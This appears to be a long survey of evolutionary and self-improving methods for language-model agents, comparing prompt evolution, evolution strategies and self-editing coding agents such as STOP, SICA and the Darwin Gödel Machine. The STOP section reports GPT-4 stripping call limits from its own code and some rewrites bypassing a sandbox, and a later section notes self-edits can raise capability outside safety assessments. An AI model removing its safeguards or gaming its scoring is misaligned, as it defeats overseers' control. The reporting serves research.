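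The steepest direction depends on how one measures the size of a step. An ordinary gradient measures it by the change in the parameters, while a natural gradient uses the change in the resulting probabilities. Suppose the policy stores a number θ(x) for each prompt and picks prompt x with probability p(x) proportional to e^θ(x). Natural-gradient ascent then increases each θ(x) at the rate f(x), up to a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. Each p(x) therefore changes at the rate p(x)(f(x) − f̄), which is the replicator equation. GRPO estimates f(x) − f̄ from a sample when it subtracts the group's mean from each reward, although it also divides by the standard deviation.

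The equation also implies that average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness, so improvement slows as the versions become more alike. In the example, the average can approach 0.7 but never exceed it, because selection only changes the shares of prompts that already exist. Only mutation can produce a better prompt. GRPO has a similar limit, since it can't reinforce a solution that the model never produces during training.

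The match is exact only when each variant's probability can change independently. In a language model, all answers depend on the same weights, so making one answer more likely also affects others, including answers to unrelated tasks. Most harness searches don't track variants' shares, and instead keep a single incumbent or a small archive. Both methods still increase whatever the score rewards, which exposes both to reward hacking.

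### Evolving the weights themselves

Evolution can also act on weights directly. Methods that do this with random perturbations are known as evolution strategies, and Salimans and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to scale them up to deep neural networks. Each round has three steps:

1. Make N copies of the model and add different random noise to the weights of each.
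2. Score every copy on the task.
3. Move the original weights towards the noise in copies that scored well and away from the noise in copies that scored badly.

In symbols, the update is

θ ← θ + α · (1/(Nσ)) · Σ Rₙεₙ

where θ stands for the weights, εₙ for the random noise in copy n, σ for the size of the perturbation, Rₙ for the copy's score and α for the learning rate. The part after α estimates the gradient of the average score of models near θ. With a single weight and σ = 0.1, suppose a copy with ε = +1 scores 0.7 and a copy with ε = −1 scores 0.5. The estimate is (0.7 − 0.5)/(2 × 0.1) = 1, the slope of the line between the two points.

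This method needs no backpropagation, the calculation normally used to work out how each weight affected the result. The program only has to run the copies, which saves a lot of memory. But a language model has billions of weights, and researchers long assumed that searching so many dimensions with random noise would not work.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 copies per round were enough, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. The method was tested on Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models, which ranged from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the better of two GRPO set-ups reached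 32.5%. On the smallest Llama model the lead was only 2.3 points. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for all their evolution strategies runs but tuned the reinforcement learning runs separately for each model, so poor tuning is less likely to explain the lead than in many comparisons of this kind.

But Countdown is a narrow test. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) objects that the study relied mostly on one dataset and did not analyse how the models degraded as training continued. According to the summary in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), the follow-up study found that evolution strategies caused significantly more forgetting than GRPO in two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and attributed this to larger changes spread over more of the weights.

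*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) disputes that explanation. In its experiments, models trained under suitable settings kept most of their other abilities even when their weights changed a lot, and it argues that overfitting to the training set better explains the earlier losses. It also reports that evolution strategies raised Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct, more than GRPO did. This may be because GRPO concentrates probability on fewer kinds of answer. The study found that the variety of outputs collapsed under GRPO but not under evolution strategies.

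### Where the analogy breaks down

Searches over prompts, skills and code have less in common with reinforcement learning, partly because they change text rather than weights. One new sentence in a prompt can alter an agent's behaviour on every task at once. Weight updates make small changes to a very large number of values, and can build up abilities that nobody could write down as instructions. In *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) distinguish declarative knowledge, which a prompt can state, from procedural knowledge, which comes with practice and is stored in the weights. They offer this distinction as an intuition that fits their results, but did not measure it directly.

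The methods also learn different amounts from each run. The grader gives GRPO only a pass or a fail, which carries at most one bit of information. In evolutionary search, the proposer also reads the transcript, so in principle one informative failure can justify a new instruction.

This affects how each method assigns credit to the steps that led to a result. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent finds the right file and then writes a faulty fix, GRPO makes both steps less likely, and only an average over many attempts shows that finding the file was useful. A proposer can identify the fix as the problem straight away, but it may also pick the wrong step. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual bottleneck in their system was a model drawing wrong conclusions from its own attempts, which later rounds or a human had to correct.

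Such corrections are possible because a person can read an evolved prompt. One prompt in their experiments contains a rule for finding the largest whole number that always divides a product such as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3). The rule counts how many of the factors each prime number must divide. For this product, 2 always divides two factors and 3 always divides at least one, so the rule gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. The correct answer is 24, because 4 always divides one of the two even factors. Zhang and colleagues found the mistake and wrote a corrected rule. The same mistake would have been much harder to find and fix in a model's weights.

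Text can also move between models, whereas a weight update fits only the model it was computed for. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the unchanged prompts that GEPA had evolved with Qwen3 8B. These prompts raised its average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. About half of the transferred gain came from one benchmark, HotpotQA, and the gains on the two maths benchmarks were 3.3 and 1.1 points. Developers can also evolve prompts for models whose weights they cannot access.

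### GEPA against GRPO

GEPA, which rewrites prompts after reading records of failed runs, is the best-known case of prompt evolution beating reinforcement learning. The comparison covers six tasks, all with the open model Qwen3 8B. HotpotQA asks questions that require several documents, HoVer asks the system to find the documents needed to check a claim, and PUPA tests whether it can get help from an outside model without revealing private details. IFBench tests instruction following, and the other two tasks are mathematics. GRPO had 24,000 runs on each task. The table gives scores in percent on held-out questions:

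| | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

These figures come from the 2026 version of the paper, which reports an average lead of 6 points for GEPA. The first version, from July 2025, left out the two maths tasks and reported an average lead of 10%. The paper still says GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer runs, but that figure counts only the 678 runs it took to reach the best prompt on IFBench. If we count every run, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer than GRPO.

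GEPA's lead over GRPO is also uneven, with HotpotQA and HoVer accounting for more than nine tenths of the net difference. On LiveBench-Math, GEPA leads by less than one question out of about 123. GRPO's 6-point lead on AIME-2025 amounts to just under two of the 30 problems, so neither maths result is much evidence of which method is better.

On HotpotQA and HoVer, the evaluator's feedback to GEPA's proposer after each run identified the relevant documents the system had failed to retrieve, while GRPO received only the score. GEPA is designed to use such feedback, and a developer who has it should use it. But the result may not carry over to tasks where the evaluator can report only success or failure.

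GRPO may also have performed below its best. Agrawal and colleagues tried several values by hand for its main settings, while Qiu and colleagues ran a systematic search for each model and found on Countdown that reinforcement learning made little progress unless its settings were precise. A gain of 1 point on HotpotQA after 24,000 runs could reflect poor settings or the small training set of 150 questions, each of which the model attempted about 160 times. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of runs. Most of their GRPO experiments trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory, but a check on a simpler version of HoVer showed a similar gap when they trained all of the model's weights.

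The number of runs also leaves out some of the computation each method does. GRPO has to compute weight updates, and GEPA makes extra calls to the model that writes its prompts. When runs are slow or expensive, for instance because an agent calls paid tools, the number of runs probably matters most, and GEPA has a clear advantage on that measure.

Zhang and colleagues, a separate team, provide a partial check on GEPA's results. Their prompt evolution resembles GEPA but chooses between prompts using training runs rather than a separate validation set. On three maths tests with DeepSeek-v3.1, a much larger model, evolution and GRPO scored within 2 points of each other. On questions that required a search engine, with the model gpt-oss-120b, evolution reached 34.0% and reinforcement learning reached 44.2%. This reverses GEPA's result on HotpotQA, even though some of the search questions came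 from the same dataset. The models, tools and feedback all differed, so the two experiments don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to claim that either method is better in general. GEPA's results are stronger evidence that prompt evolution can make large gains from few runs than that it still outperforms reinforcement learning when both methods have enough runs.

### Evolving prompts while training the weights

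If prompts and weights hold different kinds of knowledge, training both should beat training either alone. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method called E-SPL, which reuses the attempts from reinforcement learning to evolve system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In the main experiments, each round works like this:

1. Choose three prompts from the ten most recent.
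2. Have the model attempt ten problems, five times each under every prompt.
3. Update the weights, comparing each attempt only with attempts at the same problem under the same prompt.
4. Rank the three prompts by their average success and adjust their ratings.
5. Give the best prompt and its attempts to a fixed reference model, which edits the prompt. Add the new version to the population.

The comparison in step 3 separates the two kinds of learning. An attempt gains no advantage from having a better prompt than the others, so prompt quality affects the ratings and attempt quality affects the weights.

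Both the problems and the model's weights change from round to round, so a prompt that scored 60% in one round may not be better than one that scored 55% in a later one. E-SPL therefore uses only how the prompts rank against each other within each round. It feeds these rankings into TrueSkill, a system for rating players from their match results. TrueSkill estimates each prompt's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. The search favours prompts with high ratings and adds a bonus for uncertainty, so new prompts get a chance to compete.

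To edit a prompt, the reference model takes problems that the agent solved in only some attempts and compares the successful attempts with the failed ones. It suggests at most two edits per problem, then merges the suggestions from the whole batch into one revision. In about a fifth of the rounds, E-SPL also performs crossover, which adds useful instructions from other prompts to the best one.

| Success rate (%) | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | Search |
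|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt evolution only | 57.3 | 48.6 | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 56.3 | 50.0 | 38.8 | 44.2 |
| E-SPL | 60.6 | 52.7 | 45.1 | 48.6 |

E-SPL used three prompts, so it had three times as many attempts per problem as reinforcement learning alone. To check whether this explained the gain, Zhang and colleagues gave GRPO the same number of attempts. GRPO's score rose by only half a point on HMMT and BeyondAIME, so E-SPL still led by 2.2 and 5.9 points. On AIME 2025, evolving the prompts first and then training the weights scored 58.1%, lower than doing both at once, probably because the combined method keeps revising the prompts to address the trained model's latest mistakes. Writing the prompt edits made each round take about 20% longer.

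The result on BeyondAIME is the best supported. The benchmark's problems are at least as hard as those in the training set, and three runs of E-SPL averaged 44.8% with a standard deviation of 0.4. Most of the other results come from single runs on small tests. The 4.3-point gain on AIME 2025 equals just over one of its 30 problems, and the search test had 64 questions.

Crossover made no consistent difference. It raised the score on HMMT from 51.6% to 52.7% and lowered it on BeyondAIME from 45.1% to 44.5%. The headline figures are the higher score on each benchmark. This makes E-SPL look slightly better than it would if both figures came from the same version, but the difference is too small to change the comparison with GRPO.

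### Training a model to use its skills

SkillRL, a method from Xia, Chen and colleagues, combines reinforcement learning with a growing library of skills. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and used OpenAI's o3 as a teacher. The small model first attempts a set of tasks. The teacher then turns the successes into strategies and the failures into short lessons, and sorts them into general skills and skills for particular kinds of task. One general skill is to search every plausible place once before going back to any of them.

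Before reinforcement learning starts, the teacher writes thousands of example solutions that use the skills, and the model learns to imitate them. GRPO then trains the model with relevant skills in its prompt. Every five training steps, the system tests the model on validation tasks. If the success rate on any type of task is below 40%, the teacher reads a sample of the failures and writes up to three new skills. During one training run, the skill library grew from 55 skills to 100.

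On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, SkillRL succeeded in 89.9% of tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO alone and 14.8% for the untrained model. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it reached 72.7%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO. Xia, Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed on ALFWorld:

| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 89.9 |
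| No new skills during training | 84.4 |
| No general skills | 76.8 |
| No example solutions before training | 65.2 |
| Raw records of past runs in place of skills | 61.7 |

Adding skills during training accounts for 5.5 points on ALFWorld and 2.4 on WebShop. This step is only partly evolutionary, because the library mostly grows and the system adds the teacher's new skills without first testing whether they help. Selection acts on the weights through GRPO.

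Xia, Chen and colleagues attribute the whole 12.3-point lead over GRPO to the skills, but their experiments don't establish this. SkillRL's model also learned from 7,500 example solutions written by a much stronger model, while the GRPO baseline did not, and without those examples SkillRL did worse than GRPO. A fairer baseline would be a model trained to imitate those solutions, without any skills, and then trained with GRPO. The GRPO scores for ALFWorld and WebShop also come from an earlier study by another team, so other training details may have differed.

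The teacher's ability made a large difference. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own skills, its success rate on ALFWorld was 42.5%, far below what GRPO achieved without skills. Kimi-K2.5, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, improved from 71.2% to 88.5% with skills it wrote itself, and o3's help added only another 2.9 points. Zhang and colleagues report that E-SPL similarly needs a reference model that can reflect well on failures and follow instructions. In their experiments, a fixed reference model also wrote better edits than the model in training, whose weights kept changing.

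## How does a coding agent improve its own code?

Most of the searches described so far never change the program that proposes the edits. A coding agent can edit its own harness, because the harness is itself software, and an agent that can fix a bug in Django can also edit its own source files. If an edit makes it a better programmer, its next edit may be better too, and the gains could compound. A maths agent has no such feedback, because getting better at solving equations doesn't help it rewrite its own prompt.

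### The Gödel machine

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models. Schmidhuber (2003) formalized it mathematically in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine starts with a problem solver that interacts with the outside world and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The proof searcher works from axioms describing the hardware, the machine's own code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life. It tries possible rewrites and proofs until it proves that making a particular rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace any part of its software, including the proof searcher.

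This test is demanding because the proof must show that changing the code now is better than continuing the search, which might find a better change. The proof must also account for how the change would affect all later changes. A rewrite that solved current problems faster but ruined the machine's ability to improve itself would pass only if the gain outweighed the loss.

Some proofs would be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove it is worthwhile without calculating either utility exactly. But Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove, so the machine may have to skip some useful changes. It will also miss changes whose proofs take too long to find.

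For an agent built on a language model, the difficulty starts much earlier, with writing the axioms. Suppose a developer wants to prove that mini-SWE-agent would do better with a line telling the model to reproduce each bug before editing. The axioms would have to describe how billions of weights respond to the new wording, on bugs that nobody has reported yet. Schmidhuber allows for uncertainty, so the proof could concern expected reward, but it would still need a formal description of the probabilities, which nobody has.

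A program that can't prove a change to its code is an improvement needs another way to judge it. EURISKO, an early-1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on its user to remove the bad ones, according to Ren and colleagues. Today's self-editing agents, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on benchmark scores, which are much easier to obtain than proofs but are noisy.

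### STOP: an improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early self-improving program around GPT-4. Its main part is an improver, a program that takes a solution to some task and returns a better one. The first improver, which the researchers wrote by hand, asks the model for several new versions and returns whichever scores best. An improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself. To do this it needs a score for improvers, which STOP defines as

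û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over a set of tasks

Here s is the starting solution to a task, u is the function that scores solutions, and L is the language model. An improver therefore scores well under û if the solutions it returns score well under u. In each round, the current improver receives û and its own code, and its output becomes the next improver.

The main test was a puzzle in which a program had to predict the correct labels of new ten-bit strings from examples, some of them mislabeled. The correct label depends on whether a hidden subset of the string's bits contains an odd or even number of ones. With GPT-4, the average score on fresh puzzles rose over the first few rounds. The model wrote improvers that used beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, a method that accepts some worse solutions early on to avoid getting stuck.

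GPT-4 never saw the puzzle while rewriting the improver, so it could not tailor the code directly to that puzzle. One of the better improvers also beat the original on five other tasks. It scored 75% on 3-SAT, which asks for values that satisfy a logical formula, compared with 21% for the original. The gain on an assignment problem was much smaller, from 20.6% to 22.1%.

The improvers got worse over the rounds with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models. Some of GPT-3.5's improvers replaced strings at random in a small share of lines. This did little harm to short solutions but damaged the improvers' own, longer code.

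An agent that edits its own code can also change the safeguards on its search. The first improver's code limited how many calls it could make, but GPT-4 often removed those limits to "simplify" the code. When nothing else enforced the limits, versions that ignored them scored better, so the search favoured those versions. Zelikman and colleagues also generated 10,000 rewrites to measure how often GPT-4 would bypass a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code. About 0.4% appeared to do so, and a warning in the code did not lower the rate.

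### SICA

STOP's tasks were small algorithmic problems, and its improver was not a general coding agent. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, applied the same idea to a full coding agent called SICA, which can edit its entire Python codebase. SICA improves itself, whereas an earlier system, ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), used one fixed agent to improve another.

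The first version could open files, overwrite them, run shell commands and pass parts of a job to sub-agents, which are separate model sessions with their own instructions. An overseer model checked about every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck, and could send it a message or cancel its work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran most of the system, and OpenAI's o3-mini ran a sub-agent for difficult reasoning. The loop then worked as follows:

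1. Run the newest version on the benchmarks and store the results in an archive.
2. Choose the version with the highest utility so far.
3. Have that version read the archive, pick an improvement and add it to its own code.
4. Return to step 1 with the edited version.

Utility combines the benchmark score, which lies between 0 and 1, with cost and time:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

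The cost and time terms can't fall below zero. After 300 seconds the system stops the agent and halves its utility. An agent that solves a task in 150 seconds for $2 gets 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825. One that fails after 30 seconds and $0.50 still gets 0.46. One that reaches a correct solution but hits the time limit after spending $2 gets only (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35. An agent can therefore raise its utility on a slow task by giving up early.

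Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 iterations at a cost of about $7,000. The benchmarks included 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. Two more came from the researchers' own code. One asked the agent to edit a file until it matched a later version, and the other to find where a project defines a given name. The table gives scores in percent for selected iterations:

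| Iteration | SWE-bench Verified subset | LiveCodeBench | File editing | Finding definitions | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 65 | 82 | 35 | 130 s |
| 4 | 38 | 54 | 88 | 31 | 148 s |
| 9 | 47 | 61 | 88 | 40 | 126 s |
| 13 | 27 | 61 | 86 | 40 | 113 s |
| 14 | 53 | 67 | 94 | 34 | 117 s |
| 15 | 51 | 71 | 91 | 40 | 115 s |

Many of the agent's useful edits were changes to its tools. The first version could change a file only by rewriting the whole file, which was slow and used many tokens. The agent soon added tools that change a range of lines or apply a list of differences. In iteration 9 it wrote a tool that finds definitions by parsing Python code, and its SWE-bench score reached 47%, up from a previous best of 38%.

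The rise from 17% to about 50% is too large to be noise, even with only 50 tasks. The 53% figure is less reliable, because it is the highest of 16 scores on the same tasks that guided the search. The fall to 27% in iteration 13 may reflect a bad edit, bad luck or both. The next version started from the best earlier one, so the fall did not stop the search.

The five-minute limit probably also made the gain larger than the same edits would have produced with more time. Robeyns and colleagues point out that the limit probably held the first version below what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could achieve, and that much of the early improvement came from faster editing and lower costs.

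SICA showed that an agent could make useful changes to its own code with the weights frozen, but its scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, gives self-reported scores from that year on SWE-bench Verified of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The gains were much smaller on tasks where the model needed less help from its harness. On LiveCodeBench, the score ended 6 points above where it began, after falling by as much as 11 points. In a separate experiment, SICA made little progress on AIME 2024 (a maths competition) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). On its own, o3-mini scored 87% and 79% on these tests, while the starting agent averaged 76% across the two. In many runs the main agent passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some later edits lowered the score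 by adding reasoning steps that interrupted the model's own reasoning.

### Live-SWE-agent: making tools during a task

Once a search like SICA's ends, the agent it produces uses the same harness for every new bug. In *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the agent instead writes new tools while it works on a bug and discards them when it finishes. Live-SWE-agent changes only the text that mini-SWE-agent gives the model. The opening prompt explains how to write a tool as a script and says the tool need not be useful for anything else. After every command, a short message prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help.

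Some of the resulting tools are general. For example, one editing tool the agent wrote prints a warning if the text it was supposed to replace isn't in the file. The standard command sed reports success even then, so an agent using it may wrongly believe it has made an edit. Other tools suit a single bug. While working on a library catalogue, the agent wrote a script to display files in MARC, a format for publication records, so that it could read the test cases.

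Live-SWE-agent modifies itself without evolutionary search. It has no selection set or score for deciding which tools to keep, and it doesn't carry tools from one task to the next. This avoids an upfront search, which took more than 500 hours for both the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and the tools can't overfit to a selection set. But the agent may have to write the same search tool hundreds of times. Xia, Wang and colleagues suggest saving useful tools as skills, though a developer would then need a way to decide which ones to keep.

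On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the agent did better with each of four models:

| Tasks solved (%) | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 59.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 77.4 |

Each score comes from one attempt per task, so a single 3-point gain would be weak evidence, but four gains in the same direction are more convincing.

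Weaker models may not benefit. On a random sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5 Nano fell from 44% to 14% because it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 62% to 76% on the same sample, almost three times its gain on the full benchmark, which shows how unreliable a sample of 50 tasks can be.

Xia, Wang and colleagues also compared the agent with earlier self-improving agents on 60 tasks. It solved 65.0% of them, while SICA solved 50.0% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7%. The agent solved only five more tasks than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, so the result isn't strong evidence that making tools during a task works better than searching beforehand.

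### Does a better coder improve itself better?

Self-editing compounds only if an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by treating self-improvement as a coding task in the agent's own repository, so that a higher coding score also shows that the agent is better able to improve itself. The assumption is plausible for coding agents because working on their own code and working on other code both involve finding the right file, changing it and testing the result. SICA's editing tools, for example, work as well on its own source code as on anyone else's.

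But a SWE-bench task describes the problem to be solved, whereas an agent that edits itself has to work out what to change and predict how the change will affect its work on many other tasks. Robeyns and colleagues had particular trouble getting SICA to come up with ideas that were both new and workable. Early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a run that started with a poor suggestion, such as storing open files in a cache, often kept producing variations on it. Each bad idea took up a long editing session and a full benchmark run, which is one reason to look for ways to score self-edits with less computation.

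Results from HyperAgents, another self-editing system, suggest that most self-edits are poor. In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), each new version had to solve at least four of ten coding tasks before it received a full evaluation. In the median run, 5% of the 40 versions passed. The share rose to 45% when predictions about proposed changes guided the agent, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in choosing what to edit. Self-edits may also be poor because they rest on too little evidence, since earlier systems typically base each one on one agent's run on a single task, according to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026).

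Researchers can test the assumption by giving an early and a late version of an agent the same starting code and seeing which improves it more. SICA's rising scores don't test this, because its later versions also started from better code. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of evidence for recursive self-improvement, describes one such comparison. In the self-rewriting system AIDE², a discovered agent and a human-engineered one each acted as the improver three times from the same start. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. The review also notes that a coding agent's own score can differ from how well its descendants perform.

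STOP provides somewhat better evidence, because it tested the improvers from different rounds on the same starting solutions. With GPT-4, later improvers did better. But the tests measured how well the improvers improved solutions to other tasks, and Zelikman and colleagues caution that an improver can get better at that without getting better at improving itself.

Outside software, there is little reason to expect an agent that gets better at its task to also get better at editing its own code. Learning to draft better legal memos, for example, probably won't improve an agent's next self-edit. A search in such a field can use a separate coding agent to propose changes, as ADAS does, or try to improve the editing procedure itself, as HyperAgents does.

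### Does a frozen model set a ceiling?

All of these systems leave the model's weights unchanged, so better harnesses may stop helping at some point. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) sets out what would have to be true for this to happen.

Their argument starts with an agent whose quality is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and which no round makes worse. Its future gains can't total more than 0.4, so at most eight rounds can add 0.05 or more, and the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. The same is true of any score with a maximum, even if developers retrain the model. An agent that levels off near 100% on a benchmark may therefore be limited by the benchmark's maximum score rather than by its model.

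For frozen models, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues add two unproven assumptions. The first is that rewriting the harness can expand the set of changes an agent can make. For example, an agent that writes a script to run tests in isolation can use it in later rounds to check fixes it couldn't check before. The second is that every model has a ceiling, V*(W) (where W is its weights), that no harness it builds can exceed. If both assumptions hold, the agent must eventually level off at or below V*(W), but its progress may speed up before then. Raising the ceiling would require a different model or new weights.

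According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, AI companies' safety frameworks mostly call for a new assessment after training events, such as the end of a training run. If the first assumption is right, an agent could become more capable by rewriting its harness, with no training event to prompt a new assessment.

The Live-SWE-agent results are consistent with the idea that the model limits what a harness can do. Adding tool creation raised scores by 3 to 5 points, while switching from GPT-5 Mini to Gemini 3 Pro raised them by 14. But these figures cover only one kind of change to the harness, and they don't show the highest score any model could reach.

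The experiments in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* don't settle the question either. In one, mini-SWE-agent had up to four rounds to fix each of 55 bugs. With Claude Sonnet, the average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. Part of this decline was inevitable because the agent stopped working on a bug once it solved it, leaving fewer and harder bugs for later rounds. The harness also stayed fixed while the agent revised its fixes, so the experiment could not show the effect of changing it.

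The researchers also studied 401 sessions in which developers worked with AI. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), each commit tended to change less code than the one before. But they found a similar pattern in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, so the decline may just be how people normally write and polish code.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, a more decisive experiment that would keep the model fixed and compare four harnesses. The first would have no tools, the second could run tests, the third could also search the code, and the fourth could write new tools and keep them for later rounds. With each harness, the agent would work on the same tasks for the same number of rounds, even after solving them. The researchers would record the gain in each round and the share of tasks that the agent could solve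 at least once in many attempts. If that share stayed the same across all four harnesses, the first assumption would fail for these changes, and checking only the model would miss nothing. If the share rose as the harnesses gained tools, freezing the model would not be enough to show that an agent's abilities had stopped growing.

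## What does open-ended search add?

SICA always edits the version with the highest utility so far. Open-ended search instead keeps an archive of varied versions, including weak ones, and gives many of them a chance to become parents, because a later advance may build on one of them. Researchers call such versions stepping stones.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes open-endedness more strictly, as the ability to keep inventing new, interesting and increasingly complex things without a fixed objective. Coding agents that evolve on a benchmark explore in an open-ended way, but they don't meet this standard because their tasks and scoring stay the same throughout.

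### From novelty search to ADAS

The idea grew out of problems where pursuing a goal directly makes it harder to reach. Suppose a simulated robot has to find the exit of a maze, and its score depends on how close to the exit it stops. A dead end right beside the exit scores well, so a search that keeps the top scorers fills up with robots stuck there. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search ignores the goal and rewards robots for ending up somewhere new:

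novelty(x) = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours

Here x is the place where the robot stopped, and its neighbours are the stopping places of other robots, including earlier ones in an archive. Once several robots have stopped in the dead end, stopping there gets a score near zero, so the search spreads through the rest of the maze until a robot happens to find the exit.

In larger problems, most new behaviour is useless, so quality-diversity methods look for candidates that are both different and good. One of these, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into cells by their behaviour and keeps the best candidate in each cell. For a walking robot, the cells might be based on how often each leg touches the ground. A slow hopping gait is then kept unless another hopping gait is faster. GEPA selects parents in a similar way, with one cell for each validation task.

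ADAS applied the archive to agents built on language models. A fixed "meta agent" writes a new agent in code, tests it on a benchmark, and uses earlier designs and results to write the next one. Because the meta agent never changes, ADAS can't improve its own ability to find better agents. Several of the same researchers then built the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), in which each coding agent edits itself.

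### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The search starts with one simple coding agent. It has a bash tool and an editing tool that can only show or overwrite whole files. For the main experiment, on SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs the agent both when it solves tasks and when it edits itself. Each of the 80 iterations produces one new version:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few children.
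2. Give a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. The model proposes one general improvement and writes it up in the form of a software issue.
3. Have the parent implement the proposal in its own code. The result is the child.
4. Test the child, using more tasks if it does well.
5. Add the child to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scored below its parent. Otherwise discard it.

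*Darwin Gödel Machine* gives the rule for step 1 as a weight for each version:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the version solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. A version's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive. Suppose the archive holds three versions:

| | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
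|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 50% | 5 | 0.083 | 21% |
| Version B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 67% |
| Version C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 12% |

A greedy search would always choose A. The DGM is three times as likely to choose B as A, and it can also choose C. The researchers call the second factor in the formula a novelty bonus, but it measures how little the search has explored a version. Novelty search instead measures how different a candidate is. Two almost identical versions without children would both receive the full bonus in the DGM.

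Testing happens in stages to save money. Each child first attempts ten tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts another 50. If it solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts 140 more, for a total of 200. The first 60 tasks all come from two projects, Django and the documentation tool Sphinx, so an edit that suits these projects could look more useful than it is.

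The record that o1 reads in step 2 includes the official tests for the failed task, which the agent never sees, so a proposal could in principle pass on the answers. The researchers read through logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The evolved agent's gains on a different benchmark also suggest that it didn't rely on memorised answers.

### What the archive contributed

The best agent from the search solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. Some of its improvements resemble SICA's, such as tools for viewing a range of lines and replacing a single piece of text. The DGM also changed how the agent works, for example by having it make several attempts at a task and asking a model to pick the best.

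The researchers ran a second experiment on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming tasks in languages including C++, Rust and Python, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks. On both benchmarks, they compared the full search with three reduced versions:

| Best score (%) | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always edits the top scorer, like SICA | 39.7 | 30.0 |
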